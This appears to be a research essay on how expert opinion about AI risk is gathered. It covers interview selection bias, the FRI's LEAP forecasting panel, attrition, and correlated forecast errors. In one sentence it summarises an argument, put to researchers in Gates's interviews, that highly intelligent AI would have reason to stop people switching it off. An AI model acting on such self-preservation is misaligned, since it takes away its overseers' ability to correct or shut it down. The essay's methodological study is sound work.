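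The record can also tilt towards people who are willing to speak publicly. Suppose a share $s$ of interviewees is worried about AI, and that worried people allow publication with probability $a$ and everyone else with probability $b$. The expected share of worried people in the published interviews is approximately:

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

If 10 of 20 interviewees are worried, and 80% of the worried but only 40% of the others agree to publication, the published interviews will come from eight worried people and four others. The worried share rises from 50% to 67%, even though every published interview is accurate.

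Gates's public transcripts were also unrepresentative, in this case because of who was interviewed. Five of the first 11 came from people Gates had picked as especially useful to talk to about AI safety, and they had thought about the subject an unusual amount. Most researchers in the larger group had hardly considered it. Someone who read only the public transcripts would therefore overestimate how familiar AI researchers were with the arguments.

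Palisade's videos are probably more skewed. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that mainly people with something to say agreed, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade admits this on its website. In one of the videos, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

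Public statements can also understate concern. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Coxon had just resigned in protest, and nobody can check what he heard in private. If he is right, the record overstates concern because worried people are willing to appear on camera and understates it because senior staff speak cautiously, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

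### Why some answers should stay private

Experts would say less to a researcher who insisted on publishing everything. GiveWell let people refuse publication because it didn't want to discourage them from speaking frankly. An expert who knows that every word will appear online may only repeat what they have already published, in which case the interview adds nothing.

Employees of AI companies have more at stake. Even those whose contracts let them talk could damage their careers by criticising a project their colleagues are working on. Nanda and several others spoke to Palisade under their own names, but they may be the employees with the most secure positions or the most supportive managers. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

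Surveys can protect respondents better than interviews can. AIWI, an initiative for AI whistleblowers, runs a survey of AI company staff in which every question is optional and respondents don't have to name their employer. AIWI says it doesn't track IP addresses, and it advises people to use a personal device on a private network. But if researchers can't tell who answered, they will find it hard to calculate a response rate, compare companies or rule out people who don't work at one. A researcher may accept these limits when asking whether employees have a particular fear, but would need a sampling frame and a trusted third party to check eligibility to find out how common the fear is.

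### Which remedies work?

Asking for consent in advance takes little effort and prevents the complaints that GiveWell received. It may make people a little more careful during the call. The option to refuse afterwards should reduce that effect, but it also lets people withdraw their most awkward answers, which can bias the public record. A deadline, such as the 48 hours that Field and colleagues allowed, limits how long the process takes.

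Anonymised summaries can include the views of people who would never approve a quotation. They are most useful when they include how many people held each view and how many discussed it. Without those numbers, readers have to trust the author's sense of what was typical. Survey teams can often release individual answers as well, because a row of numbers is harder to trace to a person than a transcript. AI Impacts did this for its 2023 survey, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* mentions. Tom Adamczewski then reanalysed the data and published code that anyone can use, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Kauk later compared 1,321 of the researchers' answers with those of language models, without surveying anyone again.

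Delayed release suits information that is sensitive only for a while, such as a company's plans for its next model. An interviewee could agree to have the notes published in two years or after changing jobs. A delay is much worse for forecasts, because people need them before the events they predict. A team could publish the group's forecasts immediately and withhold any reasons that might identify a participant. If even the forecasts are sensitive, the team could deposit them with a third party, so that others can later check that nobody changed them.

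Question guides don't reveal anything about the interviewees, so confidentiality is no reason to withhold them. McLean published a list of questions but didn't always ask them in exactly those words. If several teams used the same few core questions, they could add up their counts without publishing any transcripts. They would also need a way to recognise experts who had spoken to more than one team, to avoid counting them more than once.

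The easiest remedy is to report how many people were asked. Field and colleagues gave the number they invited, and McLean disclosed that MIRI's side of the argument was missing. A fuller account would give the number of people invited, interviewed, and asked for permission to publish, and the number of interviews published. From "40 invited, 18 interviewed, 18 asked, 12 published", for example, readers can tell that six interviews are missing but not who gave them. With very small groups, researchers should give only the totals, because if a company has just two people working on a subject, reporting that one refused could be enough to identify both.

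## What does repeated contact with the same experts build?

Going back to the same experts can build a record of how their views change, a network of people who are likely to reply next time, and findings that people in other fields can use. The record is the best documented of these, through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched in June 2025. There is also good evidence that experts who have helped once will answer again. The main danger is that experts who read the same sources and see one another's answers make the same mistakes, so a large panel may provide much less information than one would expect from its size.

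### How does LEAP work?

LEAP's members answer five or six questions in each monthly survey, and FRI plans to run the surveys for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

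FRI looked for experts policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited researchers and people who had worked on leading AI models. Its four main recruitment lists had 4,013 names, and 280 of those people, or 7%, completed a survey. The share ranged from 11% on the policy list to 3.5% on the industry list.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. Accurate forecasts and good written reasons can also win prizes. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, so superforecasters earn about a quarter as much per hour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. At these rates, that wave cost about $59,000 before prizes and staff time, and 36 similar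 waves would cost $2.1 million.

Experts write an average of 92 words to explain each forecast, and these explanations can reveal disagreements that the probabilities alone would not. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), people who expected this early pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which suggested that dangerous capabilities had arrived. People who expected it late argued that such voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

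Short summaries can lose such reasoning. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's post on the fifth wave had left out the full report's nuance about when AI would beat FRI's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment has an interest in how people see superforecasters, but readers can check its complaint against the full report.

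### What does asking the same people again reveal?

Unlike AI Impacts, which surveys a fresh sample each time, FRI can compare each person's answers over time. It first did this in LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, by repeating a question from the previous summer.

The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The table shows the average expected level that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for people who answered both times.

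| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Some forecasts changed by more than these small averages, in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised theirs by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. Surveying new people each time would have shown only the small overall rise.

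Some of those people may not really have changed their minds. Rohin Shah said he might have given AI Impacts a different probability at another time of day, and LEAP members' answers probably vary in the same way. To find out how much, FRI could ask some members the same question twice within a few weeks, when little has happened in between.

Returning to the same people also makes it easier to detect a small change. If $n$ people answer in each round, the standard error of the change in their average is:

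$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. With fresh samples, $\rho$ is zero. Suppose 200 experts answer each time and the spread is one level. The standard error is 0.10 with fresh samples, so a rise of 0.20 would only just be statistically significant. If the same experts answer twice and $\rho$ is 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.055, and the same rise is clearly significant. Researchers using fresh samples would need about 670 experts in each round to match this.

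### What did the 2026 waves add?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has used the same scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress in several waves, so it can compare the benefits the panel expects with the harms it fears. The table combines median expert forecasts from the ninth wave with forecasts from the tenth, in June and July 2026. The tenth-wave forecasts come from FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

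| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US cybercrime losses reported in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

We can't tell from these medians whether the experts who expect the largest benefits also expect the greatest danger. FRI could find out by matching each person's answers across the two waves. It has already compared answers this way within the ninth wave, by dividing each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

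The panel doubted that these gains would make people much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 to 5.6, whatever the pace of AI progress.

FRI has to keep its wording, including any flaws, to compare answers over time. A critic of LEAP's first report argued that even the slow scenario assumes AI close to human level by 2030, but FRI describes that scenario as a world where AI is just a capable assistant. If the critic is right, people who expect less progress have no scenario that fits their view, and FRI can't rewrite the scenario for them without losing the comparison with earlier answers.

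### Gates's interviews and the follow-up

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, partly to learn what they thought and partly to interest them in AI safety. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through informal recommendations.

Gates asked the researchers when very general AI would arrive, then presented two arguments for worrying about it: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were split on both arguments. 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

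Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51% thought the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. None of the people who took action had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment, so asking people what they intended to do was a poor way to predict what they did.

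An interview meant to persuade people is a poor way to measure what they believe. Thirty researchers said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases that the analysts checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. The analysts had to decide how to count people who gave both answers, and the later answer may partly reflect Gates's influence.

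The 51% is also hard to interpret. The researchers were replying to the person who had presented the arguments, so some may have said yes to be polite. Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed, so someone who had become less worried could also have said yes. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who hadn't been interviewed, so something other than the interviews could have changed their beliefs, though not ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after the follow-up.

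Someone who wants to both measure and change beliefs could ask every question about beliefs before presenting any arguments. A different person could then run the follow-up without telling participants which answer the team hoped for.

The project kept growing after the interviews. *“AI Risk Discussions” website*, the announcement of a site based on them, describes a statistical analysis, an interactive guide to researchers' common views, and reading material chosen partly because machine learning researchers had found it convincing. The site has 83 transcripts, up from the 11 that Gates first released, because many interviewees gave permission for publication. The guide also replies to the interviewees' objections, so the transcripts are a better starting point for people who want to know what researchers thought.

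### Does it get easier to reach experts?

Gates's follow-up had a response rate of 95%, compared with 14% for Field and colleagues' first invitations. To get 20 responses, a team would have to contact about 143 people at the lower rate and 21 at the higher one. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of earlier contact, because answering Gates's email took much less time than an interview with Field and colleagues. People who had already agreed to talk to Gates were also probably more helpful than average to begin with.

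LEAP is a better test of retention because its members do about the same amount of work each time. Murphy and colleagues report that only 4% fewer experts completed the third wave of the survey than the second. The payments probably helped, so a team that asks for free advice every month would probably lose more people.

Experts can also help researchers reach their colleagues. LEAP's invitees recommended 172 people, and FRI invited them too. The paper doesn't give a response rate for this group, but 59 of the 339 experts seem to have come from outside the four main lists. FRI also used *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI, and the 12 panelists on those lists may account for some of the 59. That leaves between 47 and 59 who seem to have joined through a recommendation, or 27% to 34% of the people recommended, compared with 7% for the main lists.

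Some of the same sceptical superforecasters took part in FRI's 2022 tournament, its 2023 debate and its conditional trees study. Going back to them saved FRI from having to find and train new people, but it means the three studies are not independent evidence of what sceptical forecasters think.

Even willing experts can get tired. A participant in the 2022 tournament later recalled contributing less than they had wanted to because the work took so much effort and they were losing motivation. There is less evidence on whether experts become more open as they get to know an interviewer, though that openness may be the most valuable thing a network could provide.

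### Can other fields use the results?

The OECD's project on AI and human skills draws on psychologists, who know what a test measures in people, and computer scientists, who can judge whether AI could pass it. Education researchers can then compare the computer scientists' ratings with the results of people who took the test.

A test score may not mean the same thing for AI as for a person. Someone who passes a reading test can usually read a work contract too, but an AI system that passes might still misunderstand the contract. Psychologists would have to check whether the test predicts other abilities in AI as it does in people.

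The OECD has also returned to the subject several times, but most of its later studies replaced the pilot's long meeting with a survey and a short online discussion. If later ratings are higher, AI may have improved, or the experts may have judged it differently because they had less time to talk. Asking a few experts to rate some of the original questions in both formats would help distinguish between the two explanations.

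Economists who use forecasts of AI capabilities face a similar problem, since they also have to judge how those capabilities would affect the economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about both AI capabilities and their economic effects. They surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so the last respondents could consider several months more news about AI than the first.

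To understand the main result, it helps to start with a simpler split that Murphy and colleagues made for LEAP. If each of $n$ experts gives a forecast with a mean of $\mu_i$ and a variance of $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the combined forecast is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is the experts' own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement ($\bar\mu$ is the average of their means). Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030 and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both terms are then 100, so each contributes half of the variation. In LEAP's real forecasts, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

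Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement was mainly over the economic effects of highly capable AI, not how soon it would arrive. In an invented example, two economists expect growth of 2% a year without highly capable AI. If they agree that such AI would raise growth to 3%, but one gives it a 20% chance of arriving and the other 40%, their forecasts are 2.2% and 2.4%. If they instead both give it a 30% chance, but one expects it to raise growth to 2.5% and the other to 10%, their forecasts are 2.15% and 4.4%.

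Better forecasts of benchmark scores would therefore do little to settle the economists' argument. The economists would need evidence about how companies use capable AI and what limits growth when they do, and AI researchers have no special expertise in either. Experts are uncertain about growth even if AI progress is rapid. In that scenario, the median expert in LEAP's tenth wave expects annual growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, but gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

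When Karger and colleagues also asked about policy, experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public supported both these and broader ones, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The difference doesn't have to come from their forecasts. Someone may support a basic income for reasons unrelated to AI, and people who expect to receive a benefit may judge it differently from those who expect to pay for it.

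### Who drops out?

If the experts who leave a panel differ from those who stay, their departure can bias the record of how views change. Murphy and colleagues say that the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between LEAP's first and second waves. FRI's report on the second wave gives a figure of 277 experts, which doesn't quite fit. Only 339 experts completed any of the first three surveys, so the fall to 277 could have been at most 18%. The two documents probably count completed surveys differently.

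In total, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth surveys. At most 399 took part in the first, so at least 66% returned. That is impressive after nine months, but a loss of 4% per wave would leave only about a fifth of the original members after three years.

Drop-out alone probably didn't cause the rise in the experts' forecasts. If a third of the original experts were missing and hadn't changed their views, the average rise would be 0.13 instead of 0.20. To cancel the rise completely, the missing experts would need to have lowered their forecasts by an average of 0.40.

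The panel differed from the group of experts invited even before anyone dropped out. In the first wave, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI weights the answers to correct for this, and its main results hardly change. But the weighting counts each company employee about twice, which assumes that colleagues who declined would have answered similarly. Employees who can't discuss their work may well know things that would have led them to answer differently.

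### Do earlier rounds shape later answers?

LEAP's members can see the group's results after each wave, and as questions resolve, they will learn how accurate their own forecasts were. This feedback should help them improve, but it also makes the panel resemble a very slow Delphi study, with the same risk that members will conform to the group's view.

The eighth wave offers limited evidence on whether the two groups conform to each other. After FRI had published the first results, the gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. Conformity can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' average rose, and it would have fallen if each group had simply moved towards the other. New AI systems are a more likely reason for the rise in both groups, though the superforecasters may also have given some weight to the experts' higher numbers.

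Answering questions about AI every month could also change people in ways unrelated to the group. Members read background information for each survey and have to explain their views in writing, so they may end up better informed than other experts, or more attached to opinions they have already defended. FRI could test this by recruiting new experts from the same lists and asking them a question it is repeating for existing members. If the new experts and existing members were similar people, a large difference in their answers would suggest that membership had affected the answers.

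### How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

Murphy and colleagues note that the usual argument for averaging many forecasts depends on the judgements being independent. Experts who read the same papers and follow the same people online tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more experts like them doesn't cancel those mistakes out.

If $n$ experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

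$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 / 6.7, or about three. The table compares a panel of 20 with one the size of LEAP.

| Correlation between errors | 20 experts | 339 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 339 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the extra 319 experts add the equivalent of about a third of one independent expert. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most $1/r$ independent experts, or 3.3 here. A large panel is still useful for comparing professions and finding unusual arguments, but its average forecast may be hardly more accurate than a small panel's.

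Drawing experts from different fields helps much more than adding more experts. Suppose the 20 experts come from four fields, with five from each, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each field and none between fields. Each group of five is then worth 2.3 independent experts, and the whole panel is worth about nine instead of three.

LEAP includes four professions, but Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between their forecasts. Perhaps all four had good evidence and reached the same conclusion. Or perhaps the economists got their views on AI progress from the computer scientists, in which case their agreement is little extra evidence. FRI also gives all its panelists the same background figures, and it once gave them a baseline for AI use at work that was about half of what later research found. An error like that can affect every profession's forecasts at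 once.

Similar answers don't prove that errors are correlated, because accurate forecasters will also agree with one another. To measure the correlation, researchers need the true results for many questions that the same people have answered. LEAP should eventually provide these results. FRI could then choose new members whose past errors differed from those of the existing panel, even if the new members were no more accurate individually.
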